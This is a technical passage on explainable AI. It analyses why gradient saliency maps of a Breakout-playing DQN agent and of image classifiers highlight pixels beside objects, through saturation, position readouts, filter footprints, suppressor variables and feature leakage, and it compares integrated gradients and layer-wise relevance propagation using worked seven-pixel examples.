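with the derivatives taken at the dimmed image αx. A flat curve means that this sum is close to zero, which can happen when every derivative is tiny or when large positive and negative terms cancel. The seven-pixel network is the first case, since its only lit pixel has a derivative of exactly zero. The trained classifiers look more like the second. In them, saturation makes the map noisy and unreliable on the object without necessarily making the object dark.

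Even a single smooth detector would have a small, nonzero gradient on the ball. If the detectors in the example were dᵢ = 1 − exp(−4xᵢ), the ball's detector would respond at 0.98 of its maximum and have a slope of 0.07, compared with 4 at an empty pixel, so the ball would look black on a printed map.

The point at which a network saturates also depends on the starting image. O'Reilly's *Explainability for Image Data*, a textbook chapter, tracks a network's confidence that a photograph shows a sulphur-crested cockatoo. The network becomes confident at an α of about 0.15 when the starting image is black, about 0.25 when it is white, and about 0.9 when it is random noise. A statement such as "the network saturates at a fifth of full brightness" therefore applies to one path from a starting image to the photograph. The gradient at the original photograph is the same for every path.

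Saturation in the softmax, by contrast, dims the whole map without moving the bright parts. Miglani and colleagues show that, if one ignores the contributions of the other labels, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the raw score by S(1 − S), where S is the probability. This factor is the same for every pixel, and at S = 0.9938 it is about 0.006. A DQN's Q-values do not pass through a softmax, but an actor's action probabilities usually come from one. This may be why Rosynski and colleagues had to multiply an actor's gradients by 250 to make them visible, while the critic's were visible without scaling.

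None of these measurements comes from a game-playing agent. There is some reason to expect saturation in one, because its Q-values have to depend on whether there is a ball and where it is, but training puts little pressure on how they respond to a ball that is one per cent brighter, and the derivative measures only that small response. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the gradients of important features saturate only after a network has learned those features well. If so, the ball should be brighter on the saliency maps of half-trained Breakout agents than on those of expert ones. Researchers could test this on the 1,200 networks that Lapuschkin and colleagues saved, with a tighter outline around the ball than the original study used.

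### Outputs that depend on position

The second mechanism needs no ceiling. Suppose a network estimates where the ball is by taking an average of the pixel numbers, in which brighter pixels count for more:

p = Σᵢ i · sᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(5xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(5xⱼ)

The weights sᵢ are the softmax of 5xᵢ. They are all positive and add up to 1, so p is a kind of centre of mass. This time the ball is slightly blurred, with brightness 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at pixels 3, 4 and 5. The estimate is p = 4.

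Brightening pixel i raises its own weight and lowers all the others, because the weights must still add up to 1. The derivative of the weight sⱼ with respect to xᵢ is 5sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) if j = i and −5sᵢsⱼ if not. Multiplying each by j and adding them up gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = 5 · i · sᵢ − 5 · sᵢ · Σⱼ j · sⱼ = 5sᵢ(i − p)

The factor sᵢ is large on the ball and small elsewhere, while the factor (i − p) is zero at the estimated position and grows with distance from it. The product is largest at the ball's edges:

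| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight sᵢ | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The map is dark at pixel 4 and bright on either side, even though pixel 4 has 84% of the weight. Similarly, adding a weight exactly at the pivot of a seesaw does not tip it.

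*Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) derives an expression of the same form for networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph, and calls its two parts the value factor and the location factor. The paper is about training, which these factors slow down, and not about saliency maps. Its derivative is taken with respect to an internal map of likely joint positions, so it would equal a pixel gradient only if that map were the image itself.

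### The argument by reflection

The dark centre would appear even without the softmax, because it follows from symmetry. Let P be any estimate of horizontal position that changes to 2c − P when the image is reflected about pixel c. If the image is symmetric about c, reflection leaves it unchanged, so P = 2c − P and therefore P = c. Brightening the pixel at c keeps the image symmetric, so P stays at c and its derivative with respect to that pixel's brightness is zero.

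If P is also smooth, the same reasoning applies to the pixels on either side of c. Brightening the pixel k places to the right of c must move the estimate as much as brightening the pixel k places to the left, but in the opposite direction. The two derivatives therefore differ only in sign, and taking absolute values leaves two equally bright spots.

The argument requires the whole image, not only the object, to be symmetric about the object. If the blurred ball is centred on pixel 6, it covers pixels 5 to 7. The softmax still gives a little weight to the four empty pixels on the left, which pull the estimate p down from 6 to 5.92. The centre of the ball is now 0.08 away from p, and because its weight is large, its gradient is 0.33. The gradients on either side are 0.32 and 0.37, so the centre no longer looks dark in the saliency map.

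*Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* describes this pull towards the middle of the image and notes that a sharper softmax reduces it. Changing the 5 in the formula to 10 brings the gradient at the ball's centre back down to about a tenth of its neighbours'. A position-dependent output therefore gives a reliably dark centre only if the empty background has almost no influence on the estimate.

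A Breakout agent only roughly meets the conditions. Bricks, walls and the paddle break the symmetry of the frame, and a trained network need not respond to mirrored images in mirrored ways. A Q-value also depends on more than the ball's position. If part of it depends on whether there is a ball at all, that part can have a nonzero gradient at the ball's centre.

With the ball back at pixel 4, the example provides a second test of the "where the ball should be" explanation. The prediction from the gradient now combines the derivatives of all the pixels whose brightness changes.

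| Ball moved by | True change in p | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel to the right | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 2 pixels to the right | 1.92 | 0.27 |

Here the explanation gets even the order wrong. Moving the ball to pixel 6 changes the output twice as much as moving it to pixel 5, but pixel 6 is much darker on the map. The two bright pixels are where a little extra light would shift the estimate sideways, and they lie at the ball's edges because the image already has some weight there. This network reproduces the peaks close to the ball that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe, but the explanation fails in it. In the saturation example, the explanation gets the order right, but the peaks are far from the ball. The two examples don't show which network is closer to a real agent, but they do show that a peak beside the ball is not by itself evidence that the Q-value would change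 most if the ball were there.

To extend the position mechanism to two dimensions, suppose the ball is round and Q depends on its horizontal and vertical position, both read out by a softmax. If a and b are the slopes of Q with respect to the two coordinates, the gradient at a point u pixels to the right of the ball's centre and v pixels above it is proportional to s · (au + bv). This is zero along a line through the centre and has opposite signs on the two sides of that line. After the absolute value is taken, the map would show two bright patches on opposite sides of the ball rather than a ring. Saturation predicts no such change of sign, so a signed gradient map of the latest frame could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

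### Position readouts in robot control

Networks that control robots often contain this kind of readout. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) introduced it in a network that turned camera images into torques for a robot arm with seven joints. The last of three convolutional layers produced 32 maps, each showing how strongly one learned feature responded at each place. A softmax turned each map into weights, which the network used to compute a weighted average horizontal and vertical position. The layers that computed the torques received only these 64 coordinates and the state of the arm, so their only information from the image about the target object was in the form of positions.

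*Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning* (2015) trained a network to reconstruct camera images from such coordinates alone, and the coordinates came to track the moving objects. *Learning of feature points without additional supervision improves reinforcement learning from images* (2021) used them in agents that learn from rewards. According to *The Temporal Trap* (2025), the method is widely used, including in the standard version of Diffusion Policy, a common way of training robots from demonstrations.

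These papers show that real controllers depend on positions in the way the example assumes, but not that the objects are dark on the controllers' gradient maps. The most recent evidence suggests that they are not. In *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies that differed only in how they summarised the last layer of feature maps. The softmax readout had the highest average success rate on three simulated tasks, 90.0%, against 81.1% for averaging each map into a single number. It also had the cleanest saliency maps of the four methods compared, and these concentrated on the objects. The researchers judged the maps by eye, so they might have missed a dark spot a few pixels wide.

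The seven-pixel example may not carry over to the networks of Chen and colleagues, because its softmax acts on pixels and theirs acts on feature maps. These maps have only 3 by 3 cells for an image of 84 by 84 pixels, so neighbouring cells are about 28 pixels apart. The formula makes the gradient small at a cell close to the estimated position, but an object may be much smaller than the spacing between cells. The gradient then passes back through many layers of filters before it reaches the image, so a small gradient at one cell may not produce a matching area of small gradient in the image.

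The DQN of Lapuschkin and colleagues has no softmax readout. Its fully connected layers could learn to combine features into something like a position, but nobody has shown that they do so in a form that flips when the image is mirrored.

### A network with the opposite map

It is just as easy to build a network whose gradient map is bright on the ball and nowhere else. Keep the blurred ball at pixels 3 to 5 and give each position a detector that responds only to a sufficiently good match:

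dᵢ = max(0, 0.5xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ + 0.5xᵢ₊₁ − 1.2)

At pixel 4 the weighted sum is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1.2, so the detector responds with 0.3. At pixels 3 and 5 the sum is only 1.0, and further out it is smaller, so the other detectors are off. With the same output as in the first example, Q = Σᵢ i · dᵢ, the gradient is 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0, which is greatest at the centre of the ball and zero on the empty screen.

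This network and the saturating one both use ReLUs and give a higher output when the ball is further to the right. In the saturating network, the units are active on black pixels and the ball switches one off, so the gradient passes through the units at the empty places but not the one at the ball. In this network, the ball switches a unit on, and the gradient passes only through that unit.

A trained network contains many units of both kinds, and the formula for the gradient does not determine which kind will dominate at the ball, so this has to be measured in each network. A simple test for saturation is to dim the ball in steps from full brightness to black, leave the rest of the frame unchanged, and record the Q-value at each step. If the Q-value stays level at first and then drops, the network's response to the ball is saturated at full brightness, and the size of the drop shows how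 much the Q-value depends on the ball.

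## Why the gradient spreads over pixels next to the object

The brightest pixels on a gradient map lie near the ball partly because the network's filters are much larger than the ball. A first-layer filter in the Breakout agent covers 64 pixels of each frame, while the ball covers about two, and the gradient of a unit that responds to the ball spreads over all the pixels the filter covers. Saturation can make the ball itself dark, but it doesn't explain why the brightest pixels are near the ball and not all over the screen.

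### The footprint of a filter

Backpropagation carries the derivative of the Q-value down through the network one layer at a time. At a convolutional layer, as Samek and colleagues explain, it convolves the incoming signal with a transposed version of the filters. This amounts to stamping a copy of each active unit's filter onto the layer below, scaled by the derivative that arrived at that unit. For a pixel p of the input, the result is

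∂Q/∂xₚ = Σⱼ gⱼ · wⱼₚ

The sum runs over the active first-layer units whose filters cover the pixel, where gⱼ is the derivative of the Q-value with respect to the output of unit j, and wⱼₚ is that unit's weight for the pixel. The pixel's brightness, xₚ, affects the sum only by helping to switch units on or off. A unit that the ball switches on therefore adds all 256 of its weights (8 × 8 in each of four frames) to the map, and nearly all of them belong to black pixels.

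The ball is about 2 pixels wide and 4 high in the console's 160 by 210 pixel frame. Scaling the frame to 84 by 84 shrinks the ball to about 1 by 1.6, so it covers roughly two pixels. If all the weights of a filter were the same size, the ball would receive 2/64, or about 3%, of the unit's gradient in any one frame. Even the padded rectangle in which Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the ball's saliency would contain only about half of the unit's gradient.

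Units in higher layers depend on larger patches of the frame. Each layer widens the receptive field by (filter size − 1) × the spacing in pixels between the units below. This gives 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels for the second layer and 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 for the third.

| Layer | Positions | Receptive field | Spacing between units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 × 20 | 8 × 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 20 × 20 pixels | 8 pixels |
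| 3 | 7 × 7 | 36 × 36 pixels | 8 pixels |

A third-layer unit can thus send gradient to 18% of the frame, but unevenly. A pixel in the middle of the patch is connected to the unit by 16 routes through the positions of the lower layers, and a pixel in the corner by only one. If the weights are similar in size, the patch is brightest in the middle and fades towards its edges. This fits the soft, roughly ball-centred brightness that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe. The gradient can still reach pixels far from the ball, because the fully connected layer above takes input from all 49 positions.

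This spreading puts most of the saliency beside the ball, but it doesn't make any single pixel there brighter than the ball, because an even filter gives all 64 pixels the same score. When Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the region around the ball has more saliency than the ball, they may mean the total, which large filters and a tiny ball are enough to explain. If they mean the average per pixel, something must also lower the gradient on the ball, such as saturation or an output that depends on position.

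The footprint is not specific to gradients either. The squared-weight rule for the lowest layer of the relevance maps has the form

Rₚ = Σⱼ (wⱼₚ² / Σₖ wⱼₖ²) · Rⱼ

This also covers the whole 8 × 8 patch in all four frames. The relevance maps were still much tighter around the ball, so the difference must come from the higher layers, which determine how much each first-layer unit receives.

A likely reason is that the gradient does not depend on whether a unit is strongly or barely active. Suppose two first-layer units feed the same second-layer unit with equal positive weights. One covers the ball and has an output of 1. The other covers an entirely black patch, so its input is just its bias, which is small and positive and gives it an output of 0.05. Both units pass on the same gradient. The relevance rule for the upper layers divides relevance in proportion to output times weight, so the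 unit on the ball receives 1/1.05, or 95%, and the other receives 5%. How much this matters in a real agent depends on how many of its units are barely active over the empty screen.

### Four frames in one picture

To estimate the ball's velocity, a network has to compare frames. In the simplest case, it subtracts the ball's position in an earlier frame from its position in the latest one, so it needs weights on both frames. The gradient then has a bright area for each frame in the stack, at or around the ball's position in that frame.

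Suppose the ball moves one pixel per frame and each frame's gradient falls entirely on the ball, with equal strength. Merging the four frames gives four equally bright pixels in a row. Only one is the ball's current position, so 75% of the saliency lies beside the ball, even though each frame's map highlights only the ball. With real filters, each pixel becomes a patch, and the patches overlap in a streak along the ball's path.

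Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the ball doubles its speed once it hits a brick in the third row, which allows a simple check. If the stack causes the smear, the bright area should stretch along the direction of travel from then on, while the filter footprint would stay the same size.

The relevance maps in the Breakout study also merged the four frames, but with a sum instead of the ℓ₂ norm. If a pixel has the same score in all four frames, the sum is four times that score and the norm is twice it. If a pixel scores in only one frame, the sum and the norm are equal. Summing therefore favours objects that stand still, like the tunnel, by up to a factor of two, which is far too little to explain why the gradient maps showed no response to the tunnel.

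### Inputs that cancel noise

A model may also need weights on inputs that carry no information about what it predicts. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

A linear model can predict a signal s from two inputs, s + d and d, where d is an unrelated disturbance. Subtracting the second input from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Both inputs are therefore equally bright on a gradient map, although the second is useless by itself for predicting s. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

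The empty part of a Breakout frame is always black, so it contains no random noise to cancel. But a ball detector could still work this way, because it has to tell the ball from wider objects such as the paddle. For example, a unit could have a weight of 1 on a central pixel and −½ on the pixels to its left and right. A one-pixel ball in the centre gives 1, and a long bar across all three pixels gives 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. The bar corresponds to d. When this unit responds to a ball, the two side pixels are black, but the absolute values of their gradients add up to the gradient on the ball. Plotting the saved networks' first-layer filters would show whether they have this form.

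The weight on a suppressor can be larger than the weight on the signal. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, build on examples that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. They study a classifier with two inputs that share correlated noise, only the first of which depends on the class. In the best possible linear classifier, the weights have the ratio

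w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two inputs. With the variances they use for their illustrations, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The uninformative input would then be very slightly brighter than the informative one.

The problem can be worse in non-linear models. In another example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁ and s₂ are now two independent signals, and the label is the sign of s₁ · s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁ · s₂, so its sign always matches the label. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), which equals (−1, 1, 2) when s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1. In the saliency map, the input that contains only the disturbance is then twice as bright as either of the others.

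Haufe and colleagues' 2014 paper also proposed a remedy for linear models, the Pattern method, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the first example the output is s, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero. Kindermans and colleagues later extended the method to deep networks as PatternNet, but Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on non-linear tests. Their own method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one image and then applies the covariance step to similar images from the training data. On a benchmark of 64 by 64 pixel images with shapes hidden in noise, PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods they compared.

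It is debatable whether a map that marks a suppressor is wrong. The model does use x₂, and its predictions would be worse without it. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish inputs that influence the model from inputs that are statistically related to the target. In their two-input example, both inputs influence the model but only the first is related to the target. They argue that an explanation should mark only related inputs, since a doctor who sees that a model's diagnosis depends on a patient's sex may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on sex too. The model may be using sex only to correct a measurement whose normal level differs between men and women.

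Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) concede in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model actually uses. That is the right aim for someone who wants to know how an agent works, and the side pixels of a ball detector belong on the map. But their brightness doesn't show that the agent expects something to happen there.

The word "uses" is ambiguous here. If the disturbance d increases by 1, both x₁ and x₂ increase by 1 and the output stays the same. The gradient for x₂ describes a different change, in which x₂ alone increases by 1 and the output falls by 1. The disturbance cannot produce that change by itself.

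Suppressors don't explain why the gradient and relevance maps for Breakout differ. Haufe and colleagues say that LRP also gives weight to suppressors, as do integrated gradients and several methods that work by changing the input.

### Uninformative blocks that light up

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested gradient maps on images they had built so that they knew which part determined the label. Each image had two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained an uninformative square pattern that was the same in every image.

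The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting every pixel of the uninformative block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Their gradient maps still highlighted both blocks. When the researchers trained new networks on images in which the digit was always on top, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. The lower block contained the same pattern as before, so the pattern had not caused the earlier highlighting. The first networks' maps had highlighted that block because a digit appeared there in other images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

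A smaller version of the task, with ten inputs, shows how this can happen. One of the first five inputs is +1 or −1, the other nine are 0, and the label is the sign of the non-zero input. A network can compute the label without locating that input, because the sum of the first five inputs always equals the label. The gradient of that sum is 1 at each of the five inputs, so only a fifth of the gradient is on the input that determined the label.

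Shah and colleagues proved a general form of this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. On their simplified data, some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is the same size in every block where the signal can occur and zero in every other block. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units solved the ten-input task perfectly, and their gradients showed the same pattern.

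A Breakout ball can be almost anywhere, so it meets the condition for leakage. But leakage alone would brighten the whole area where the ball can move, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues saw peaks near the ball. Leakage therefore seems to explain faint saliency scattered over the background better than it explains the bright patch near the ball. The paddle could be used to test this. It moves only left and right, so leakage from it should appear only in a horizontal band at its height.

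Integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion also marked the uninformative block, and LRP sometimes marked only that block. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. Unless the pictures exaggerate tiny effects, covering part of the block's pattern must have changed the networks' scores, though not by enough to change the label. The networks may therefore not have ignored the block entirely, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

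Nobody knows in advance which pixels matter in ordinary photographs, so Shah and colleagues tested the gradient by using it to rank the pixels. They trained one new network on images that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom-ranked ones. If the gradient marks useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever the images kept fewer than about 40% of their pixels. A simpler network passed the test on photographs of house numbers. The method assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, so the block images, where the useful pixels are known, are stronger evidence.

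### Switches, strides and averaging

Some of the brightness beside an object is noise, which Samek and colleagues attribute partly to the ReLUs. A ReLU blocks the gradient when it is off, so the gradient jumps whenever a small change in the image switches a ReLU on or off, even though the output hardly changes.

If an output rises steadily with a slope of 0.5, a fine zigzag on top can change its gradient a lot. The teeth may be only 0.01 high, but if their sides add slopes of +1 and −1, the gradient is either 1.5 or −0.5, depending on which side of a tooth the input is on. Neither value describes the overall trend. A map made of thousands of such derivatives looks speckled.

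A related cause may be that features irrelevant to the decision still get through the ReLUs and show up in the map, as *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes. The paper's method removes weak signals at each layer during the backward pass.

Strides, the steps by which a filter moves across its input, add a regular texture to the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows this with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter moves in steps of two, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the weights. In the gradient of the summed output, one pixel in four is −1 and the others are +1, although the image is uniform.

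The first layer of the Breakout network has a stride of 4, so the corresponding texture repeats every four pixels, which is more than the width of the ball. As the ball moves across the screen, it can pass over bright and dark points of a pattern unrelated to it. The map is also not guaranteed to move smoothly with the ball. Away from the edges of the frame, shifting an object by 8 pixels shifts the output of the third convolutional layer by exactly one unit, but shifting it by one pixel can change the pattern of active units.

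Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this fine grain in image classifiers. It increased most at max-pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest response in each small area, and this was also true in an untrained network. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the grain. They also found that strides contribute to it, which is the only one of these findings that applies to the DQN, because the DQN has no pooling layers.

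They also removed the fine detail from the gradient and used the rest to predict the output for slightly changed images. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradient, which suggests that much of the fine detail carries little information about how the network responds. Filtering it out made the maps of ImageNet photographs more faithful by their measure, but the same filter could work poorly for Breakout. The ball is only two pixels wide, so smoothing would spread its saliency over the neighbouring pixels.

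SmoothGrad instead averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. In the zigzag example, the copies land on both sides of the teeth, so the average is about 0.5, the slope of the trend. Taking absolute values before averaging would give (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, twice the correct slope.

Averaging reduces only errors that differ from copy to copy. Every copy passes through the same 8 × 8 filters on the same grid, so the footprint and the stride texture remain. Feature leakage also remained at all three noise levels that Shah and colleagues tested.

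Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image overcomes saturation only if the noise is strong enough to reach the sloping part of the response. In the saturating seven-pixel network, the ball has brightness 1 and its detector is flat above 0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never takes the ball's brightness below 0.5, so its average gradient stays at zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ball's pixel falls below the threshold in 16% of the copies, and its average gradient rises to 8 × 0.16 = 1.3. The neighbouring pixels have average gradients of 5.0 and 8.4, so the ball is still a dark spot in the saliency map. For an output that depends on position, averaging doesn't help if the image is symmetric about the ball, because each noisy copy has an equally likely mirror image with the opposite derivative at the centre, and the two cancel.

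### Networks trained to resist small changes

Changing how the network is trained does more than averaging. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the worst change moves each one by ε in the harmful direction. To first order, that changes the output by

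ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

To resist such changes, a model therefore has to keep the sum of the absolute gradients small, which favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. For example, the gradients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have an ℓ₂ norm of 2, but the absolute values add up to 4 in the first and 2 in the second.

The ten-input task shows why this can also stop leakage. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every input. A network that adds up the first five inputs cannot do this, because the changes can shift the sum by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is more than the signal of 1. Suppose instead that the network ignores any input between −0.35 and 0.35 and adds up only the amounts beyond those limits. The four empty places contribute nothing even after the worst change, and the signal is still at least 0.65, well above the 0.35 limit. The gradient of this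 network is 1 at the signal and 0 at the empty places. The adversarially trained network in their experiment had a similar gradient map, in which the correct input stood out clearly.

The same happened on the stacked blocks, where the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted the digit and not the other block. In the test with photographs, Shah and colleagues compared three more architectures by keeping 20% of the pixels. With ordinary training, accuracy on the top-ranked pixels ranged from 5 percentage points lower to 2 points higher than on the bottom-ranked ones. With adversarial training, it was about 15 points higher.

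Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the first-order argument for networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They studied a method closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the network width grow and the changes shrink, its solutions converge to a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet showed the same trend. Even small values of ε made the gradients sparser while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

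However, a sparse gradient is not the same as one that marks the right object. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparseness when they limited the ℓ₂ norm of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel, yet the networks that left the uninformative block dark in Shah's experiment had been trained with an ℓ₂ limit. Changes within an ℓ₂ limit also fool a network that responds to every place where the signal might be, so training with them can discourage leakage without favouring a gradient on very few pixels.

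In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured both the benefits and the drawbacks. They scored sparseness with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the saliency. They also measured how much a map changes relative to the network's output when the image changes slightly (lower is better).

| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Instability relative to output |
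|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |

The maps became sparser on all three data sets, but only slightly on ImageNette, which has the largest photographs and where accuracy fell the most. The maps also became less stable relative to the output. Bhusal and colleagues recovered some of that stability by adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. On ImageNette, this lowered the instability score from 2.88 to 2.77 but reduced accuracy further, to 66.6%.

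Adversarial training produces a different network, which may solve the task in a different way, so a clean map of the new network is no evidence of what the original network used.

All these experiments used image classifiers. Adversarially training a Breakout agent would help separate the causes of the brightness around the ball. The training should reduce leakage and switching noise, but an agent that depends on the ball's velocity would still need weights on the ball's earlier positions, so a map that merges the four frames should still show a trail behind the ball.

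## Methods that divide the output among the pixels

A gradient map shows how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in each pixel. Finding how much each pixel contributed to the output requires dividing the output itself among the pixels, which gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all attempt to do. Their maps often lie closer to the objects in an image than gradient maps do, but a map can highlight the object and still misrepresent how the network produced its output.

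### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each derivative by the brightness of its pixel:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model without a constant term, these products are the pixels' exact contributions and add up to the output. But in the first seven-pixel network, the ball saturates its detector, so the ball's pixel has a derivative of 0. Every other pixel has a brightness of 0, so all seven products are 0 although the output is 4. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this multiplication can address saturation, but here it removes even the dark spot that marked the ball on the gradient map.

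The second network estimates the position of a blurred ball that covers pixels 3 to 5. Its scores are −0.17 at pixel 3, +0.17 at pixel 5 and 0 everywhere else, so they sum to 0 even though the estimate is 4.

### Integrated gradients

Multiplying by the input still uses the gradient only at the finished image, where the detector has already gone flat. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the image x. It then multiplies the average by the pixel's change in brightness:

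Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. As α grows, the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change.

With a black baseline, the method solves the saturation example. The derivative at the ball's pixel is 8 until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 4. Multiplying this by the ball's brightness of 1 gives the ball the full output of 4. The scores for the position network are less simple, and the table lists them for the ball's pixels from left to right. All other pixels get 0.

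| Example | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, ball at pixel 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Position, ball centred on pixel 4 | −0.17, 0, +0.17 (total 0) | −0.34, 0, +0.34 (total 0) |
| Position, ball centred on pixel 5 | −0.17, +0.17, +0.18 (total 0.18) | −0.19, +0.67, +0.48 (total 0.96) |

The scores in the second row correctly add up to 0, because the network's estimate is 4 both for a black frame, where all seven pixels have equal weight, and for a ball in the middle. When the ball is one pixel further right, the estimate rises to 4.96 and the scores add up to the difference, 0.96. The centre of the ball gets a score of 0 when the ball is in the middle and 0.67 when it is one pixel further right, although it carries 84% of the weight in both images. In absolute values, the second row has the same dark centre as the gradient map.

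The choice of baseline can completely change the scores. With an all-white row as the baseline, the scores in the saturation example add up to 4 − 28 = −24. The ball gets 0 because it is as white as the baseline, and every other pixel i gets −i. In Breakout, an all-black frame, which seems the natural baseline, has no paddle, walls or bricks. An agent never sees such a frame in play, so its Q-value there may be almost anything, and the scores would divide up the difference between the actual frame's Q-value and that value.

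A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero, so the cleared tunnel would always be blank. A better baseline for the tunnel would be the same frame with the bricks put back. Only the tunnel's pixels would then have nonzero scores, and these would add up to the change in the Q-value that the missing bricks cause.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP needs no baseline image. It starts with the output and hands it down through the network one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same:

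f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

Each unit k has some relevance Rₖ, which it divides among its inputs. In the basic rule, as Samek and colleagues give it, an input's share is proportional to its activation times the connecting weight:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ xⱼwⱼₖ / (Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ + ε) ] · Rₖ

The small number ε prevents division by zero, but it makes conservation approximate. If the denominator includes a unit's bias, the bias also receives a share of the output, which is not passed on to any pixel.

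The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ α · (xⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σⱼ(xⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ − β · (xⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σⱼ(xⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ ] · Rₖ

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and α − β must equal 1 to keep the total constant. Suppose a unit without a bias receives contributions of 6, 2 and −3, so that its output is 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. The rules divide it as follows:

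| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 |

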